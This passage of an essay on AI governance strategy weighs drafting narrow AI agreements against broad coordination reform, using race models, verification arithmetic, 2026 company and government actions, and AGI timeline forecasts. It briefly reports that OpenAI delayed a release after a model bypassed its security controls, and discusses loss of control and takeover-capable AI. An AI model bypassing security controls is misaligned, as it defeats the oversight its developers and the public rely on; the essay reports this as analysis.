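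There is better evidence that training can improve judgement. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency for American intelligence services ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. About an hour of training made their forecasts roughly 10% more accurate, and the effect lasted for months. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to improve how institutions make decisions.

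But the volunteers gained nothing by being wrong. An official who knows that a project is failing may keep quiet to protect his budget, and a government may overstate a rival's progress to justify its own program. Training doesn't change those incentives. The tournament tested individuals and small teams, not whether rivals reached better agreements, and a badly run institution may not adopt better methods. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that AI could make agreement much easier, which might shorten the delays, but we can't tell from the past by how much.

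### How crises shorten the wait

Getting busy governments to care is often the slowest part of coordination, and a scare can make them care quickly. Efforts to protect the ozone layer had moved slowly for more than a decade when British scientists reported a large hole in it over Antarctica in May 1985. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 28 months later.

Other cases were faster still. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. By the following August they had set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a ban on most nuclear tests. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect others.

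In all three cases, much of the work was already under way before the crisis. Governments had signed a framework convention on ozone two months before the news of the hole, nuclear powers had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and officials already had voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents. The crises hurried governments through the last stage of a longer process. The resulting agreements were also fairly narrow. Reporting an accident doesn't prevent it, and the superpowers went on building warheads for more than 20 years after they banned most tests.

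A crisis doesn't guarantee fast coordination, either. Covid-19 began spreading in early 2020, killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet the members of the World Health Organization didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025. People tend to remember the crises that led to treaties, which makes crises look more useful than they are.

These cases suggest that a narrow agreement can take a few months if the text is nearly ready and everyone is frightened. An agreement that changes how industries work is more likely to take 10 to 20 years to have any effect. An AI agreement might shorten the wait between signing and effect, because a company can stop training a model in a day, whereas CFCs stay in the air for decades. A general improvement in how countries coordinate would probably take longer than either kind of agreement, judging by the slow growth of the Montreal Protocol.

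People who expect advanced AI soon therefore have more reason to prepare particular agreements than to wait for governments to become wiser. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of an AI accident bad enough to frighten governments but not bad enough to destroy them. The chance of at least one such accident in the next five years is about 67%, and a workable agreement that is ready now could be used whenever it happens. If drafting the agreement and working out how to verify it takes three years, only accidents in the last two years count, and the chance falls to 36%. The preparation has to come first because nobody can choose when an accident happens or be sure that the first serious one will leave time for a treaty.

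## How much coordination a safe transition needs

Drafting one AI treaty in advance is a much smaller job than making governments better at reaching agreements in general, and the transition-first strategy depends on that difference. General reform can wait if good engineering or a deal among a few companies is enough to get through the transition safely. But if the United States and China have to trust each other's inspectors, people who put the transition first may have to do much of the work of improving coordination anyway, and with less time to do it.

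### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple model to work out how careful competitors would be in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins.

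The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's *enmity* toward its rivals. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0 and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Every team then chooses the same safety level and has a 1/*n* chance of winning. To find that level, imagine one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

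The team now also wins if its capability is up to *ε* below its best rival's. Since every capability is equally likely, this raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so turning a loss into a win gains it *se*. The expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost comes in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, because its AI is now *ε* more likely to cause a disaster. That cost is *ε*/*n*. No team wants to change its safety level when the two are equal:

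*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. With *μ* = 1 and an enmity of *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity to 0.5, both choose complete safety. Halving the number of teams would raise safety as much as halving enmity, so the paper recommends both merging projects and building trust.

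### When knowing more makes the race worse

In the paper's most surprising result, teams take more risks when they know how capable they are. A weak team that knows only its own capability cuts corners because it is unlikely to win otherwise.

If everybody's capability is public, the leader's safety level *s* depends on its lead *g*. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *g*. It will hold back only if overtaking is worth no more to it than letting the leader win, that is, if *s* − *g* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*). So the leader can keep a safety level of at most *g*/*e* without being overtaken. With *μ* = 1, two teams are a third of a point apart in capability on average, which allows very little safety if they are bitter rivals.

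The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

This complicates the case for opening AI companies to inspection, because an inspector who let rivals learn how close they were to each other could make them more reckless. But the parties to an agreement need to know about each other's precautions, which a confidential auditor of the kind Forethought describes might report without revealing their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats secrecy as one of the harms of racing because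 it makes public debate about the risks harder. The two papers are compatible, since the 2013 result applies to teams that have no agreement.

### What later models change

Developers in the 2013 race choose once, and one of them wins. In *To regulate or not* (2019), they go through many rounds. Those who follow safety procedures lose some of their payoff in every round and move more slowly than those who ignore them. Only the careless developer bears the risk, although the paper says its main results still hold if the harm spreads to others.

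*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the possibility that people find out a developer has skipped safety precautions and refuse to use its product. In an invented example, each round is worth 10, which two developers share in proportion to their speed. Precautions cost 1, and a careless developer works 1.5 times as fast. Two careful developers earn 4 each. A developer that turns careless while its rival stays careful earns 6, or nothing if customers find out. If they find out at least a third of the time, its average falls to 4 or less, so it gains nothing by being careless. This favours inspection, as long as the carelessness is discovered before either developer has won.

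A promise to share the prize reduces enmity instead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the 2013 model to companies that commit to giving away part of any enormous profit. Companies that expect a share even if they lose have less reason to fear losing, and in the formula above, lower enmity has the same effect as fewer rivals.

Other writers dispute the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the argument that states are in a prisoner's dilemma that justifies racing. It argues that a state that understood its own interests wouldn't race, because racing raises several risks, may bring smaller benefits than it seems to, and makes the other side more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a mathematical model, and its subtitle makes a similar claim, that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. If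 these papers are right, governments need better information more than they need enforcement.

Governments may still act on what they believe the payoffs are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Enmity in the model is a belief about what a rival's victory would mean, and both arguments and events such as a spy scandal can change it.

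### Four plans and their requirements

Supporters of a safe transition have proposed roughly four ways to achieve it, which differ in how many parties must take part and what those parties must be able to check.

| Plan | Who must take part | What somebody must check | Why parties would comply | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment work under continued competition | Any company willing to do it | The safety of its own models | Recruits, customers and reputation | Safety stays expensive, or a careless company wins |
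| A lead held by one coalition | The United States, its allies, chip makers and owners of data centres | Chip exports, rented computing power and theft | Export licences | Members race one another, or China catches up |
| An industry agreement on pace | The leading companies, and a government to permit or impose it | Training, internal use and releases | Law, or only reputation if it is voluntary | Antitrust law, weak standards and outsiders |
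| A verified international halt or limit | The United States, China and any other country with enough chips | Data centres everywhere, including hidden ones | Fear of retaliation | A secret project, or a party that prefers to race |

Alignment work under competition requires the least from other people. Amodei expects companies to adopt one another's safety methods once somebody has published them, and he argues that the right choices can make the risks very small. In the race model, this work amounts to raising *μ*, because a team then gives up less of its score to be careful. If researchers halved that loss, so that *μ* rose from 1 to 2, two bitter rivals who didn't know each other's capabilities would go from a 50% chance of disaster to none. If they did know, the risk would fall only from 67% to 42%. Five bitter rivals would still face a 60% risk even without that knowledge.

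The plan needs almost no coordination but a great deal of technical success. Zvi objects that it assumes good operations and moderate caution are enough to make AI acceptably safe, which may hold for today's systems but fail for superintelligence. Amodei doesn't rely on the plan alone. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he thinks self-regulation is insufficient because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

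### Spending a lead

The plan is for a coalition to get far enough ahead of less trusted rivals that it can slow down at the dangerous moment. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei argued in January 2026 that China was several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity. He thought the critical period would probably fall within those years and saw no reason to help China's AI industry during it. He now wants limits on China's remote use of data centres as well as on chip sales.

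The leader's formula, *g*/*e*, shows both the appeal and the weakness of this plan. A lead of 0.4 with enmity of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.8. But if the measures that protect the lead raise enmity to 1, by convincing the other side that losing would be a catastrophe, the same lead allows only 0.4. A coalition that doubled its lead would gain no safety if enmity also doubled.

A plan to use the coalition's lead for testing also needs an agreement between the leading American companies, because a company that delays alone could lose its own lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking account of Amodei's proposals, cites his estimate that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the front-runner spends four months on testing and its closest American rival is three months behind, the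 United States stays ahead of China, but the front-runner falls behind its rival.

A government could force AI developers to coordinate by combining their work in one national project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks how much such a project would still be racing against other countries. It suggests that the project could commit to sharing the benefits, build defensive technology or give rivals more information. But it considers firm commitments to share benefits technically infeasible for now, so China would have to trust a weaker promise.

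China might also close the gap in chips. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, believes Chinese chip makers are probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). President Trump said the same day that he would accept selling China no chips, but that China would then make its own (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Both could be right, depending on how long the coalition needs its lead to last.

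### Agreeing on a pace

An agreement between the leading companies would need few signatures. In Amodei's September essay, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress, with government support because some forms of cooperation are legally difficult. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, propose shared limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass humans, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold.

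By November Amodei wanted a law that, as Diario TI describes it, would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and when they released it. Regulators could block any of these steps. Amodei prefers capability thresholds, which a model could not pass without a matching improvement in safety, to a cap on computing power. He would let a qualified agency choose the numbers. Most of the difficulty is in choosing them, because an agency with too little expertise would have to ask the companies what counts as dangerous, and each company would give an answer that favored its own next model.

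The investor David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", since big companies can afford fixed costs that start-ups can't. Restricting the law to frontier companies partly addresses this objection, but safety advocates then worry about the smaller models it leaves out, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, sees the regulator as the weak point. He complains that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

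Companies can't make the deal themselves in the meantime, because antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the companies on 18 September, six days after the companies' leaders publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. The subscribers claim that customers get less for their money when companies agree to progress more slowly than competition would dictate. They don't object to any company slowing down alone.

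The law lets a company hold back alone, which in a prisoner's dilemma leaves it worse off if its rivals don't, but may forbid the companies from agreeing to hold back together. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. The lawsuit may fail, since four people praising an idea in public on the same day is weak evidence of a contract. But a company's lawyers could still advise against another meeting even if they expect to win.

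### Checking a limit between countries

An international limit on AI needs to include at least the United States and China. Because no court has authority over both, each would need its own way to check whether the other was complying.

Chips are the easiest thing to inspect, because training a large model takes buildings full of them and a lot of electricity. Telling what the chips are doing is harder, since the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions with a permitted one. Measuring how capable a finished model is requires the deepest access. A rule about computing power is therefore easier to verify than the capability thresholds Amodei prefers, even if his thresholds are closer to the danger. An American agency could test an American company's model from the inside, but it is hard to imagine China's best laboratory giving that agency the same access, or an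 American laboratory giving it to a Chinese agency.

Suppose a forbidden training run takes three months and inspectors visit a random 10% of data centres each month. They have a 27% chance of visiting the data centre involved before the run ends. If they visit 30% each month, the chance is 66%. These figures hold only if the inspectors know where all the data centres are and recognise a forbidden run when they see one.

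Better training methods also weaken a limit on hardware over time. In another invented case, a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train, and inspectors are confident that nobody is hiding more than 10,000. If researchers halve the number of chips needed every year, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could train the model after about 3.3 years. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on training methods, which is much harder to observe than a building.

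*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists how countries could verify a joint slowdown among its open questions. It also suggests measures that build trust without proving compliance, such as working together on safety, sharing security research and showing each other examples of misaligned AI. A demonstration might do more than an inspection if it persuaded both governments that neither could control the AI it was racing to build. In the terms used earlier, the race would then change from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game.

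### How long the delay has to last

The plans depend on one another more than the table suggests, and they need more coordination the more extra time safety takes. A company can delay a model by a few weeks on its own. For a delay of several months, American companies need an agreement with one another, because they are only a few months apart. A delay of more than 6 to 12 months would use up their lead over China, so they would need China's agreement or controls tight enough to slow China down by as much.

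Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By his own estimate, the democracies' lead over China is too short for them to delay that long without slowing China too. His September plan ends with global coordination, but only "to the extent this is possible", and he insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He is relying on chip controls to provide much of the extra time, but they may not provide it.

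Even so, a two-year delay would require a small number of governments and companies to agree about one technology, not new democratic institutions or an end to rivalry. To that extent the transition-first argument holds up. But such an agreement still lacks reliable inspection and a penalty that a great power would fear. Agreements on climate and engineered diseases are weakened by the same gaps, so anyone who solved both problems for AI would also have started on general reform, even if that wasn't their aim.

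### What companies said in 2026

The year's events give some evidence of how much competitors will coordinate. Their statements are the weakest evidence, because they can easily talk about restraint without practicing it.

In July, employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and two of his co-founders, who could change their own company's pace, among the signatories. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they were asking for a way to slow down later if necessary. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that pacing was in everyone's interest and that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

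Amodei's September essay went further. Within hours, the heads of rival companies endorsed a slower pace. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei warns about, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, several companies made public statements again. Besides the proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. That same week, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, said there was no way forward without regulation. According to Ya Libnan, there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

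These statements fit both the idea that companies feel trapped and Sacks's view that big companies want rules their smaller competitors can't afford. Both could be true of the same company. A company that asks for a regulator with the power to block its releases sends a stronger signal than one that praises a slower pace, but it gives up nothing until such a law passes.

### What companies did alone

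Unilateral acts are better evidence, because they require someone to give something up. In February Anthropic changed its commitment to pause and no longer promised to stop alone while a competitor was close behind. This is the clearest sign in the record of competitive pressure, since the company made the earlier promise when it was far from having to keep it. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves that judgment to the company itself.

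OpenAI's delay in September came after a model bypassed its security controls. A developer whose systems break out has its own reasons to stop, including lawsuits, angry customers and the risk to its computers. The delay shows that competition doesn't override every other concern, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if the danger fell mainly on other people.

Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model is more informative because no incident caused it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 others to follow. The company had also fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some, but far from all, of the lost time. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in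 such a close race and may extend the delay.

The announcement is limited evidence. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market 11 days earlier, and few companies will ever be better able to afford a delay. Diario TI also reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so a rival can't count on them.

Not everyone else slowed down, either. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after Hassabis had backed the direction of Amodei's September essay. Google hadn't promised any particular pace, but if Anthropic hoped that rivals would match its restraint, those releases were discouraging.

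### What they signed

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have independent board members review the results.

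The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes, though Trump called it "morally binding". The threat of punishment comes from older laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned companies against citing safety to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, so the agency could discourage an agreement on pace.

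On 3 December, officials and signatories of the accord agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by the end of January. Auditors could help with hidden actions, but none of these commitments slows any company down, which may be why six competitors agreed to them so quickly.

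The United States and China agreed in late September to hold regular talks on AI, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official statements, which are nearly identical except in what they call the technology. The two governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in or by November, and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel, like the hotline set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis, could stop an accident from turning into a war without limiting what either side builds.

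In November Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Afterwards he announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start. Bessent was more specific, saying both leaders had agreed that a human must always be involved in launching a major military operation.

That would be a valuable rule, although checking it would mean inspecting another country's chain of command. Bessent also explained that it had been possible because it had "nothing to do with competition", and said that American companies still had to keep their lead. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. By early December 2026, neither government had accepted a limit that would weaken its position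 in the race.

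## How to divide effort when the deadline is uncertain

Nobody knows how many years are left to reach an AI agreement that would bind both Washington and Beijing, or to do the slower work of making people better at coordinating in general. A donor or government can split its money and people between the two, but it's hard to decide how large each share should be when the deadline could be three years away or thirty.

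### Foresight and leverage

Broad work can succeed even if its supporters are wrong about the future. The EA Forum entry on broad and narrow interventions collects several imagined cases. In Beckstead's, someone in 1500 reads a novel about telephones and wants people in the future to have them. He knows almost nothing about how a telephone might work, so drafting designs would be useless. He would do better to teach, or to resist religious and political threats to science, and leave the telephone to people who know more. The essayist Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman of the same period who wants to prevent human extinction and so spends his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. Brian Tomasik thinks a well-meaning person in 1800 would almost certainly have picked the wrong specific cause, but might have been right to promote peace, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone.

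Tomasik's list comes close to putting coordination first. But these are stories about what people would have done, and they span centuries. Forecasts generally get worse the further ahead they reach, so the stories are weaker evidence about a choice whose results may arrive within 20 years. According to the same entry, Toby Ord replies that most existential risk now comes from technologies that didn't exist before about the middle of the 20th century. Nobody in 1500 could have done anything specific about those technologies, whereas the chemists who warned about CFCs in 1974 had correctly identified a specific threat.

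The case for targeted work is that if superintelligence is close to inevitable, nearly all of anyone's influence on the far future depends on affecting how people develop it. Working on that directly should then achieve more than relying on the indirect effects of broader work. The forecast doesn't have to be very reliable. For example, a hypothetical targeted project does 10 units of good if AI turns out to be the decisive event and none otherwise, while a broad project does 2 units either way. The targeted project does more good on average if the forecast has more than a 20% chance of being right.

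Ord adds that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work, so an extra dollar should do more for targeted work. This is a good objection to broad work as a whole, but a weaker one to putting coordination first. Much of that money presumably goes to education and science, and very few people seem to be working directly on the general ability to coordinate.

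### Questions that can wait for better researchers

Forethought's paper on a century of progress in a decade discusses when people could leave a problem to an aligned superintelligence. Some of the organisation's researchers have since turned the idea into a rule for choosing what to work on, because there are more open questions about AI strategy than people to answer them. They expect AI to eventually make humanity's capacity for this kind of research 100 times greater, and roughly guess that this will happen in about five years, though it could take anywhere from 18 months to 15 years. Work done today on a question that can wait until then would add almost nothing to the later research. They therefore recommend concentrating on decisions that will come up earlier, and doing a little low-effort work on the rest in case the extra capacity doesn't arrive.

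By this rule, people can postpone designing a legal system for humans and superintelligent agents, or a scheme for sharing out galaxies, but they need to find out now which checks on power will stop working once governments rely on AI, and how to spread coordination tools without helping cartels. The rule doesn't favour either strategy outright, because it postpones both some of the grander institutional designs that supporters of coordination-first might want to begin now and much of the work on aligning superintelligence, which many supporters of transition-first consider most important.

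Ord replied that the argument would succeed if people knew which topics would receive this extra research in time, but they don't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that, before the answer is needed, AI does more than 100 times as much work on a topic as people could do now, and a 50% chance that it adds nothing. Today's work keeps less than 1% of its value in the first case and all of it in the second, so its expected value falls by about half. If the chance of AI help is 90%, the expected value falls about tenfold. Halving the value often shouldn't change anyone's plans, since the best project in one area is fairly often more than twice as good as the best in another.

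He then applies this to a whole community. He assumes *logarithmic returns*, the pattern in MacAskill's argument for short pauses, so each additional person adds less than the one before. Two equally important topics should then receive total effort in proportion to the chance that work on each will still matter. If 100 people divide themselves between an urgent topic and one with a 50% chance of becoming redundant, about 67 should take the first and 33 the second. Even if that chance is 90%, about 9 people should still take the second topic.

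These shares are only as reliable as the pattern of returns they assume. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argues that this pattern holds in fields made up of many different one-off problems, such as research and lobbying, and finds support for it in data on drug approvals and past scientific progress. The pattern fits a research field better than a single treaty, because the first tenth of the work in a field may be the most valuable, while a treaty with a tenth of the signatures it needs may be worth nothing.

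Cotton-Barratt also answered Ord in defence of the postponement rule. He accepted the arithmetic but questioned using a simple discount. He argued that someone who works on a late question today is working for the worlds in which AI help never comes, and should plan for those worlds. They probably look worse than the others, which could make effort there more valuable or more hopeless, and he wasn't sure which. Making sure the help arrives might be better still. He also thought it was often reasonable to put the chance of help arriving above 90%. For example, he suggested that people living before the industrial revolution could have safely predicted that humanity would have far more capacity for thinking about space strategy by the time anyone went to the Moon.

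Ord agreed about planning for particular worlds but still found 90% hard to reach. Outsiders may not have access to the best AI systems. AI may become excellent at engineering well before it is any good at philosophy. An answer may also have to exist years before anyone acts on it, because people need time to get used to it. This delay is a particular problem for coordination, where an answer that only one side accepts is useless. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk* warns of mistakes in both directions, because people can easily let excitement or fear determine which questions they hand over to AI.

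### Work that takes calendar time

The postponement rule applies to thinking, which AI could speed up enormously, but much of coordination involves other kinds of work. Governments come to trust each other partly by seeing promises kept, and an inspection scheme with yearly visits needs several years to build a record, even if an AI system designed it in an afternoon. Coalitions, systems for detecting new diseases and the careers of senior officials also take time to develop, and extra research can't eliminate that time.

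Even a clever idea may have to wait until governments are willing to accept it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their nuclear bomber fleets, but each needed proof that the other had done so. Somebody eventually thought of sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces in the open, where the other side could see them from above. An AI system might have proposed this in seconds, but both governments still had to accept destroying aircraft they had already paid for.

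In a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, Ord gave several reasons why the timing of work matters. People are *nearsighted*, so detailed plans for a distant danger are likely to miss it, which favours waiting. Other reasons favour starting early. A large movement is harder to redirect than a small one, skills and organisations take time to grow, and some work has *serial depth*, meaning each step must follow the one before. He recommended spending more of the next decade on setting a direction, learning and growing. That decade has passed, so by his reasoning the balance should have shifted somewhat towards direct work.

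Slow tasks are a reason to start early, but not all of them are part of fixing coordination in general. Trust and a record of inspections take time to build, and an AI treaty needs them as much as a reformed United Nations would.

### A reform that takes twenty years

A hypothetical example shows how much the deadline matters. Suppose a general reform of how countries reach agreements takes 20 years, about as long as the ozone treaty took from the first warning to a measurable effect. Suppose also that the AI transition has the same chance of arriving each year, and that the average wait is *m* years. The chance that the reform is ready in time is then e^(−20/*m*), where e is about 2.718. This is 14% if the average wait is 10 years and 51% if it is 30.

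With the shorter wait, a narrow agreement that takes three years would have a 74% chance of being ready in time. For the same effort, the general reform would have to do about 5.5 times as much good to have the same expected benefit. With the longer wait, the agreement's chance would rise to 90%, but the reform would have to do only about 1.8 times as much good.

This calculation may undervalue the reform, because it counts a reform that arrives a year late as worthless. A late reform might still be useful after the transition, and a half-finished version might help before it. In the table, a reform finished late is worth half as much as one finished in time, and only if civilisation survives the transition. The chance of survival is 80%, as in the earlier example. The figures show the expected share of the reform's full value.

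| What the reform is good for | Average wait of 10 years | Average wait of 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| It helps only if complete before the transition | 14% | 51% |
| It also helps afterwards | 48% | 71% |
| Its benefits build up evenly over the 20 years, but only until the transition | 43% | 73% |
| Its benefits build up evenly and continue afterwards | 66% | 84% |

With the shorter wait, the expected value is nearly five times higher in the last row than in the first. So people who argue about whether there is time for general reform may disagree less about AI than about which kind of reform they mean. Training officials to forecast better starts to help as soon as the first class finishes. A treaty that needs a minimum number of members, as the Montreal Protocol did, does little until it takes effect, so it belongs in the first or second row.

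The reform's value after the transition is also the easiest to exaggerate. If there is a 50% chance that AI would help the survivors make the same reform anyway, the 48% in the second row drops to 31%. A late reform could even be worth close to nothing if people had already lost their bargaining power, a danger that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

### When forecasters expect it

In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord compares several forecasts of advanced AI. They include his own and those of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*; Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI; and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Each person is predicting a different event.

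| Forecaster | The event | Best single estimate | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (early 2025) | AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything | 2026–2027 | Almost certainly by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental work | 2030 | 80% chance of falling between 2027 and some time after 2050 |
| Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job on the job as easily as a person | 2032 | |
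| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the speed of scientific and technical progress | 2038 | 80% chance of falling between 3 and 100 years away |
| Erdil | AI that can do all remote work | 2045 | |

Each single estimate except Amodei's is a median, so the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come before that year as after it. The estimates aren't directly comparable because they are for different events. AI could do nearly all remote work and still be unable to overpower anyone, or it could become dangerous while people kept some remote jobs for legal reasons. Ord admits that his definition is vague, but he chose it to mark the date by which people need to have solved alignment or paused development. Someone who forecasts a more measurable event still has to work out how it relates to that date. The deadline for coordination might be even earlier,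 since rivals will stop bargaining once one of them has an irreversible lead.

The ranges matter more than the medians for anyone planning a slow reform. If the event had a constant yearly chance of happening, a 20-year reform would have only about a 3% chance of being ready in time by Kokotajlo's median, and 31% by Ord's. But Kokotajlo's actual forecast gives at least a 10% chance that the event comes after 2050. Erdil's forecast gives the reform roughly an even chance. Amodei rules out having enough time for the reform, and the others in this group think it is possible but not certain.

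There is also good reason to doubt the forecasts themselves. Over five years, the average expected wait for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell from about 50 years to about five. In surveys of thousands of AI scientists in 2022 and 2023, the expected wait shortened by about 30% in one year, and individual answers varied widely. The figures in the table also predate the acceleration that Amodei described in September 2026. In July 2026, Ord still gave 2038 as his median but said he couldn't rule out nine months.

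### Shares for early and late arrivals

Early arrival deserves more effort than its probability alone would justify because, as Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, more people will probably work on these risks in future, and they can't help with a danger that has already come. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives soon, when only 10 people will have prepared for it, and an 80% chance that it arrives later, when 100 will have. With logarithmic returns, one more person is worth 0.2/10 on the early case and 0.8/100 on the late one, so their time is 2.5 times as valuable when spent on the early case.

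Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, reached a similar conclusion about money. Funders concerned with AI risk were then spending at most 3% of their capital a year. Their model tentatively supported spending at least 5%, and in some cases as much as 35%.

This premium goes mostly to narrow work, such as drafting an agreement on testing or finding out how to verify it. But the premium can be too large. Ord thinks governments hedge far too little against AI arriving soon, while specialists may now be betting on it rather than hedging. He once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he forecasts only a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect,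 it remains their best option about half the time even after they allow for the chance that AI comes first.

His examples of slow work that succeeded include Giving What We Can, which he helped start in 2009 and which more than 10,000 people have since joined, and the field of AI governance, which barely existed ten years ago. A fair test would also count the organisations and fields that failed. AI governance is also aimed at getting through the AI transition, which shows that slow work needn't be broad.

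A long wait would also change which work is worth doing. Ord points out that by 2035 there could be different leading companies, a different kind of AI and two more changes of president. American export controls might have pushed China to build its own strong chip industry. A deal tailored to today's four or five leading companies could be useless by then, as could a plan that relies on America's present lead. General skill at making and checking agreements would probably keep more of its value. The two strategies therefore insure against different futures, since narrow deals are most useful if AI comes soon, and a 20-year reform can only be finished in time if it doesn't.

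Individuals don't have to hedge in the same proportions as the whole community. An official who can help draft an inspection agreement this year should probably do that, and a younger official with a real chance of running a foreign ministry in 2040 shouldn't give up that chance just because AI might arrive first. Splitting one small team between a treaty and a general reform could easily leave both unfinished.
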